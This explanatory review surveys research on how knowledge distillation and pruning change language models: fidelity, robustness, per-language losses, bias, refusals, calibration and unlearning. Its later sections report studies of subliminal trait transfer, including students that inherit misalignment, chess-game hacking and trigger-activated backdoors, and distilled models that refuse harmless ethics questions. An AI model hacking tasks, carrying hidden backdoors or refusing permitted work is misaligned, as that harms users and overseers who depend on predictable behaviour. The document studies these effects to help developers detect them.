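Students may disproportionately copy their teacher's mistakes. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with separately trained networks and with students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. In many settings, the distilled students resembled the teacher hardly more than these controls did. Where the resemblance was clearly greater, most of the added agreement was on examples the teacher got wrong. For one image classifier, agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about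 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its correct answers.

Some of this imbalance is expected, because a reasonably accurate control already agrees with the teacher on many of the questions the teacher gets right. But the distilled students did copy the teacher's errors, and here they gained no accuracy in return. The best distilled students scored 64.4%, while students with the uninformative teacher reached 65.7%. The language models in these experiments were tiny and trained on Shakespeare, so the result may not apply to large decoders.

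### Does closer copying make a better student?

Current language models trained by distillation do not seem to match their teachers reliably. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often the student's final answer matched the teacher's and how much the wording of their written solutions overlapped.

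Agreement between student and teacher on final answers correlated significantly with student performance on only two of six arithmetic tests, both times negatively (−0.63 and −0.37), and on none of the eight commonsense tests. Overlap in their written solutions didn't predict performance either. Performance here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, since the same analysis shows it falling as students get larger. A student may therefore reach the right answer by different steps from the teacher's, which matters to anyone who reads the working to check the answer.

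Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, did find a strong relation between students' gains in accuracy and their gains in agreement with the teacher, in image classifiers trained on varying amounts of data. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, distillation raised accuracy by 25 points when the student had a tenth of the teacher's training data, but by only 2 points when it had all the data. Softening the true labels uniformly, without a teacher, raised accuracy by only about half a point in either case. The small gain from a real teacher when the student has all the data helps to explain why Mason-Williams and colleagues got good results from an uninformative one, since their students had as much data as their teachers.

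The same explanation partly accounts for the difference between the language and image results. A student with few examples depends on the teacher for information it can't get elsewhere, so copying the teacher helps. Ramesh and colleagues' students had already learned from large pre-training collections and could solve many problems without copying the teacher's approach.

But the two studies also measured different things. Lanzillotta and colleagues counted only the agreement with the teacher beyond that of an ordinarily trained student with the same design and data. Ramesh and colleagues used total agreement and pooled students of several sizes, so differences between the models could have hidden a real effect. Distillation may also affect image and language models differently. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that it made the internal features of image models more like the teacher's, but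 often made those of language models less like the teacher's. Repeating the language experiment with different amounts of data, and subtracting the agreement of an ordinarily trained student, would show which explanation is right.

### Familiar and shifted test data

Benchmarks usually draw their test questions from the same source as the training examples, so a model can do well by relying on shortcuts, patterns that happen to predict the label in that dataset. In MNLI, for example, two sentences that share most of their words are often labeled "entailment". The HANS test contains 30,000 artificial examples designed to detect reliance on such shortcuts. "The doctor thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer thanked the doctor", although the words are identical.

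Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned BERT and several compressed versions on ordinary data, then tested them on shifted data. They tested the models trained on MNLI on HANS, and those trained on FEVER, a fact-checking task, on a version of FEVER in which a claim's wording no longer gives away the answer. The table shows accuracy. All the six-layer models have 66 million parameters.

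| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM, six layers | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| BERT without its top six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Small BERT, ordinary pre-training | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |
| BERT with 20% of weights removed | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
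| BERT with 60% of weights removed | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 |

DistilBERT keeps 98% of BERT's score on MNLI. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, BERT scores only 9.8 points above chance and DistilBERT 1.2, so DistilBERT loses nearly all of BERT's modest ability on this test. Even mild pruning does harm that is not visible in MNLI scores. Removing a fifth of the weights left MNLI accuracy unchanged but lowered HANS accuracy by 4.3 points. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads had much the same effect.

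The loss was small on a shifted test of paraphrases from Wikipedia, where DistilBERT scored 48.1% and BERT 48.9%. BERT already did poorly on this test, so distillation had little accuracy to reduce.

Du and colleagues traced the problem to shortcuts by dividing the MNLI questions into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. Pruned models scored 16.1 points lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones with 40% of their weights removed, and 22.7 points lower with 85% removed. Small size seems to matter more than the presence of a teacher, since the two undistilled six-layer models did almost as badly on HANS as the distilled ones. The evidence for the researchers' claim that distillation itself is also to blame is therefore weak. To reduce the problem, Du and colleagues estimated each training example's difficulty and smoothed the teacher's targets accordingly, which improved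 results on shifted data without lowering them on familiar data.

### Losses by language

Pruning harms some languages much more than others. In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov (2025) pruned six decoders with Wanda, using sample inputs from 15 languages, and measured perplexity in each language. For Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity rose from 11.4 to 19.6 at 50% sparsity. In the Llama models, much of the damage appeared between 45% and 50% sparsity and was worst in languages with less training text, mostly outside the Indo-European family.

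A developer who works only in English could easily miss this. When Choenni and Titov used only English sample inputs, as in the original Wanda experiments, English perplexity did not jump this way. The pruning method that works best in English is also not always the best for other languages. RIA, a newer method, was slightly better than Wanda in English at 50% sparsity (25.05 against 25.16), but worse on average over the 15 languages (20.5 against 19.6).

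One multilingual pruning method changes Wanda's score to protect weights whose inputs vary strongly between languages, and it prunes less in layers that respond similarly to all of them. It lowered average perplexity from 19.6 to 18.6, reversing about an eighth of the increase caused by pruning. It also helped with 15 other languages that were missing from the sample inputs. Choosing a smaller dense model may help more, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 50% sparsity did no better on multilingual tasks than the dense 3-billion-parameter one.

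### Toxicity and social bias

Compression could plausibly make a model either less or more biased. A small model may retain less of the offensive text in its training data, but it may also rely more on crude associations because it has less capacity for exceptions.

Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, found evidence that distillation can make a language model less toxic. They distilled GPT-2 into students with four to ten layers, had the models continue thousands of prompts, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. Toxicity fell as the students got smaller, including on prompts from a source outside GPT-2's training data. Xu and Hu attribute this trend to distillation rather than size, because it did not appear in a family of dialogue models that other researchers had trained at several sizes without distillation.

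Xu and Hu's students also produced much shorter texts, which could explain some of the drop in toxicity, since a shorter text has fewer chances to contain something toxic. On randomly chosen prompts, texts from students with copied weights averaged about 55% of the length of GPT-2's. Xu and Hu acknowledge that the students were also worse at predicting text.

This second problem also affects the bias results. On WinoBias, which compares sentences that differ only in a gendered pronoun, smaller students chose the stereotyped version less often. A weak model could approach an even split between the two versions simply because it is worse at predicting which word fits. On StereoSet, a broader test of stereotypes, bias stayed about the same. Xu and Hu did not test pruned models for toxicity or bias.

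Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which students showed more gender bias than their teachers, apparently because they overlearned the most common patterns in the teachers' outputs. Xu and Hu themselves cite a study of image models in which compression barely changed the overall error rate but harmed performance more on examples with rare features.

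*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ways of training models to reason in writing and suggests that toxicity and bias can change independently in the same model. Distillation from a reasoning teacher kept toxicity closer to that of the original instruction-tuned models than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning did, but it passed on or amplified bias. A low toxicity score is therefore poor evidence that a distilled model treats groups of people alike.

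### Refusals and safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Distillation can weaken this training even when every example is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used about 15,000 ordinary instructions to distill larger models into three small ones that already had safety training. One version of the training text contained the usual chat markers, which show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin, and another was plain text. All models received chat-format prompts in the final test. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is safer.

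| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
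| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The fine-tuned models learned from the same instructions without a teacher. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, they became about as unsafe as the distilled models, so further training on ordinary text explains most of the damage in those cases. On HarmBench, distillation made Llama and Gemma less safe than fine-tuning did. Using plain text usually preserved more refusals but improved instruction following less.

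In tests by Budathoki and colleagues, the student's chat format did serious damage only when the teacher also used chat format. Llama's HarmBench rate was 39.8% when both models used it, 13.4% when only the student did and 11.4% when only the teacher did. Gemma also stayed close to its original level when only one model used chat format. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage.

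Training a student on a teacher's refusals can also make the student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, though the Llama change could be due to chance. For Qwen, the increase was largest in the three languages with the least training text, from 8.0% to 14.1%. All three students also lost 4.6 to 7.8 points on GSM8K.

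The most likely cause is the kind of refusal in the training data. About a third of o1-mini's answers carefully discussed a sensitive subject instead of flatly refusing, and the student models may have learned to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. Removing these answers reduced the damage and made two models safer than they had been before training, but the loss in arithmetic remained.

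Distillation can also transfer refusals when the procedure is designed for it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. It reports that the students acquired the teacher's safe behaviour without its habit of refusing harmless requests.

Pruning poses a different risk, because it can remove neurons that a model needs to refuse harmful prompts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, note that refusals can depend on a small number of neurons, and that removing them substantially weakens the model's safety training. A pruning method that scores neurons on ordinary text may remove them. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a method that detects harmful prompts and protects the parts of the network involved in refusing them. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama,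 Qwen and Gemma models all refused more harmful prompts with this protection than with an otherwise similar method that used the same computation, by up to 50%. Some of the refusals lost to ordinary pruning could therefore have been kept without more computation.

### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Software often depends on calibration, for example when it sends every answer below a confidence threshold to a person.

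Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was an ensemble, the student that copied it most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Students trained on the teacher's own training images were also more accurate but less well calibrated than students trained on images new to the teacher. Choosing a student by accuracy alone can therefore mean choosing worse calibration. Du and colleagues report that compressed BERT models were overconfident on easy examples, which fits their reliance on shortcuts.

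The evidence for recent decoders is less direct. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, models distilled from a reasoning teacher declined to answer only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where admitting ignorance would usually be right. They refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned originals. They were also better at keeping private information secret in most tests. The models' caution didn't shift uniformly, so a developer can't correct the change by moving a single threshold.

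### A short test plan

Before replacing a model with a compressed version, a developer should run both on the same inputs and compare them case by case. The following tests cover the main risks:

- **Changed answers.** Take at least 1,000 inputs from real use and count the answers that became wrong separately from those that became right. With 1,000 inputs and a true flip rate of 5%, the measured rate will usually be within 1.4 points of it.
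- **A baseline for agreement.** Compare the original with an independently trained model of similar accuracy, and credit the compressed model only with agreement beyond that level.
- **Generated text.** Measure total variation on text from the intended use, then have both models write complete answers. Include problems with several steps, since removing layers can ruin arithmetic while classification scores hold up.
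- **Shifted data.** Write or collect examples in which the usual shortcut gives the wrong answer, and include material from a source that the training data didn't cover.
- **Languages.** Report every language separately, including any that were missing from the sample inputs or the distillation text.
- **Refusals.** Use harmful and harmless requests in the chat format and languages that users will use, and repeat the test after every further round of training.
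- **Bias and toxicity.** Score them separately, on outputs of equal length.
- **Confidence.** Group answers by stated confidence, check the accuracy of each group, and set any threshold again for the compressed model.

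## What the student inherits without being shown it

A student can pick up traits from its teacher's written answers even if a developer first reads them and deletes anything unwanted. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They trained language models on lists of numbers written by another model, and the students took on that model's favourite animal, although no list mentioned an animal. Students also picked up harmful behaviour this way, so the effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, matters to anyone who distils a model without knowing its full history.

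### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The teacher and student start as copies of the same base model. The researchers give the teacher a trait by fine-tuning it or by placing an instruction, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt might tell it to love owls, for example. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that breaks a strict format. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the base model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, then ask about its favourite animal in many different wordings. Control students train on numbers that the base model wrote without any instruction.

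The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. In one test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues kept only its correct solutions and removed any that showed signs of misalignment. The student trained on what remained still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

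Inadequate filtering seems unlikely to explain the transfer. Language models asked to find the trait in the data could not do so reliably, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples. Changing the student gives better evidence. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher gave the trait to GPT-4.1 nano students but not to Qwen2.5 students, although a hidden reference to owls should have influenced both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. In the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the stated condition for transfer is that the teacher and student have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

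Two later papers report how often a behaviour appeared before and after training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a Qwen2.5 model named the wolf as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests more complex behaviour, including attempts to win a chess game by hacking it. Teacher and student were the same size in every case.

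| Behaviour | What the teacher wrote | Before | Control student | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wolf | numbers | 8.9% | not given | 50.4% |
| Counts letters correctly | answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Tries to hack the chess game | numbers | 10.9% | at most 7.3% | 58.3% |

The wolf figure comes from the best of ten training settings, and the setting that Cloud and colleagues had used gave only 20.8%. The chess teacher tried to hack every game, and its students acquired a little over half of that tendency. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the prompts with male names.

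Some traits pass to the student only if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill that no model could have learned elsewhere. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The predictions of a student trained on the words alone explained none of it, though that student learned to answer with four numbers.

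### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let w be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and w + d the teacher's weights after it acquires its trait. For an input x, let f(x) be the starting model's output and J the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If d is small, the teacher's output is approximately f(x) + Jd.

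The student starts at w and minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

s = η Σ JᵀJd

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying by d shows whether this step points towards the teacher:

d · s = η Σ |Jd|²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. The sum is zero only if the teacher's new weights produce the same outputs as the old ones on every training input, to first order. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs contain, so training on numbers can move the student toward the teacher, just as training on sentences about owls can. It also holds for KL divergence, where the squares have non-negative coefficients.

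One example is a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. The student and teacher both start with weights of 1. The teacher's weights have since moved to 1.3 and 1.1, so d, the change in the teacher's weights, is (0.3, 0.1). On the input (1, −4), the student outputs −3 and the teacher outputs −3.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by (−0.01, 0.04). The first weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's change and d is −0.003 + 0.004 = 0.001, which is still positive.

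The guarantee covers a single small step and doesn't establish how large the effect on a particular trait will be. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Adam's first step would change the two weights in the example by amounts of equal size, say (−0.01, 0.01). The product with d would then be −0.002, so the student would move away from the teacher. Training on sampled tokens gives the same gradient, on average, as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but filtering the text removes that equality. If teacher and student start from different weights, the derivation doesn't apply.

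Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested how far a teacher's weights can move from the starting weights it shares with the student before the effect disappears. Their networks had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Raising the teacher's learning rate moved its weights further from the shared start. At the rate where student accuracy fell to 10.4%, the teacher was still 94.8% accurate. A student can therefore fail to inherit an accurate teacher's ability when the teacher's weights have changed too much.

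### What carries the trait

A teacher model's favourite animal rarely affects which numbers it writes. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes the transfer of such traits to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly prevented the transfer, which explains how a student can pick up a trait from sampled text without the teacher's probabilities.

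A developer who tries to remove whatever distinguishes the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones may reduce the transfer without ending it. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), banning a wide range of visible features cut the transfer to 26% of its original size.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's hidden states on average. Adding this shift, called a steering vector, to an unmodified model's hidden states makes the model behave much as if it had received the instruction. During training, the student's hidden states shifted in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

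This explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector to the model never changed its stated preference, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. It also suggests why the effect disappears when the student and teacher have different base models, since each model represents the trait by a different direction, with different side effects on the numbers it generates.

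However, one vector doesn't account for everything. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the vector that most improved letter counting and reached 48.8%, while their best student, trained only in its attention blocks, reached 59.8%. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, contradict Blank and colleagues more directly. They found that students imitated a steering vector if the teacher's trait had come from such a vector, but not if it had come from a system prompt. The two groups used different models, and Hadley and Gultepe computed their vectors from requests to describe an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the instruction that gave the teacher its trait. A vector computed from animal descriptions may not capture what the instruction does.

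Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the effect if the trait passed through meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine. The increase instead supports the idea that teacher and student share accidental connections between numbers and animals, which a separately trained model would lack. The conference's abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives increases of 2.7 and 1.8 times, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

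### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which trains only small low-rank matrices added to a model's weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest at a medium rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights, or when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent. This would be reassuring for compression, because distillation usually trains the whole student.

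Other experiments contradict both claims. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer when training all the weights, and also with plain gradient descent after a search for suitable settings. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, although this needed a much higher learning rate than Adam (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). The failures probably reflect particular training settings rather than a general limit. Results differ between research groups even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

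The system prompt also affects how often an inherited trait appears. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time was tested with the system prompt used in its training. The rate was 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. A developer who tests a student without its training prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how the effect grows with the strength of the teacher's trait. They steered two chat models to different degrees, trained students on benign data, and tested them on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama 2 students inherited little until the steering passed a threshold, after which the transfer ratio was 0.25 to 0.32. For Qwen2.5, the ratio rose continuously, up to 0.61. A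 weak trait in the teacher may therefore transfer clearly in one model family but not at all in another.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passed to students through on-policy distillation too.

### Teachers and students with different weights

In compression, the student has often never shared weights with its teacher. Tang and colleagues tested such pairs systematically with Pythia models, most of them with 160 million parameters. Each student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured one animal. The table shows how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

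| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These students beat their controls far more often than expected by chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary, but they make a large difference. Most students from mismatched pairs stayed within the range of the controls, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

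Sharing a base model no longer gave a consistent advantage in on-policy distillation on the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a higher probability as the next word even when the text mentions no animals, and the student learns to do the same, so much of this transfer needs no hidden signal. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million one. Filtering the text is therefore a weak safeguard if the student also trains on probabilities, whatever weights it started from.

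### Smaller students

In the few experiments with smaller students, size affected transfer, but not consistently. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy tests, the 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A 6.9-billion-parameter teacher, however, did pass the preference to smaller students.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers two hidden properties: practice on a benchmark, and a backdoor that produced a refusal when a particular trigger appeared. One 1.7-billion-parameter teacher practised on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on numbers from this teacher raised the student's score from 50.0% to 56.3%, while training it on numbers from an unpractised teacher lowered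 the score to 47.4%. The practised teacher had seen only the practice questions, so the student may have inherited a better way of answering multiple-choice questions rather than facts. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student gained almost nothing.

The backdoor passed to students through the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts, though less to smaller students. It hardly passed through written answers. The table shows how often students refused when the prompt contained the most effective trigger.

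| Student | Same size as teacher | Smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B and 0.6B) | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma (4B and 2B) | 85.5% | 56.5% |

Most of these results come from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because a backdoor leaves the teacher's answers unchanged unless the trigger appears, while training on a benchmark can change them on all inputs.

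A student may be able to learn the backdoor without the teacher if the distillation prompts contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers of 3 or 4 billion parameters into students of 0.5 or 1 billion. The string "tq" at the end of an instruction triggered a refusal, and 150 of the 3,000 training prompts contained it. Other students trained on the same prompts with human-written answers, plus the refusal wherever "tq" appeared. The table shows the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average rate with six other two-letter strings, in percentage points.

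| Models | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 0.5B | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned nearly all of the backdoor from the 150 examples, while the Qwen student needed its teacher to learn it. The Qwen teacher refused after almost any two-letter ending, but its student was more selective. A student's backdoor can therefore differ from its teacher's, and a search for the teacher's exact behaviour could miss it. Sumit and colleagues recommend training one student without the teacher to distinguish what students inherit from what they learn from the data.

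### Students cut from their teacher

None of these experiments used a pruned student. If a developer makes a student by pruning the model that has the unwanted trait, the student starts with some of that trait in its weights. Repairing the student with the original model as teacher then trains it to restore the teacher's behaviour, including the unwanted trait.

The outcome is harder to predict if the teacher acquired its trait after the student was cut from an earlier version. Suppose the cut changed the shared weights by c, and acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by d. To first order, the student's next step can't have a negative dot product with d − c, the gap between student and teacher. Its dot product with d alone can be negative, so repairing the cut could work against acquiring the trait. A large cut also takes the student outside the range where the approximation holds,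 and Chauhan and Shah's results suggest that this could block the effect.

It is therefore an open question how much of a trait survives pruning and repair, but a developer could test this with modest resources. The developer would give one copy of the teacher a harmless preference, leave another copy unchanged, prune and repair both in the same way, and compare the two resulting students. Repeated pruning needs a separate test. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through several generations of distillation and found that they usually faded or held steady, but it doesn't report on pruning.

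### Distilling a model with a suppressed ability

Training a student from random weights is slower than starting from a copy of the teacher's weights, but it can keep the teacher's unwanted abilities from passing to the student. Lee, Foote and colleagues studied unlearning, or training a model to lose an ability such as knowledge about weapons, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Unlearning usually hides the ability rather than removing it, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

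The researchers first tested the best possible result of unlearning. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers and still differ in how easily someone can restore a dangerous ability.

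Developers rarely have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three ordinary unlearning methods. They suppressed Korean in one model and multiplication and division in another, then distilled each into a randomly initialised student of the same design. In every case the student relearned the suppressed ability more slowly than its teacher, but the difference was smaller when the teacher was poor. One method left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the problems it should have forgotten, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

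Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α made the suppressed ability harder to restore, but the student took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training text.

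Pruning also damages a model before distillation repairs it, but it is designed to keep the most useful weights, which may include those that hold the suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues used a student the same size as its teacher, so their result doesn't show that pruning has the same benefit. A developer who compresses an unlearned model should fine-tune a copy of the student on the forgotten material and measure how quickly the ability returns.
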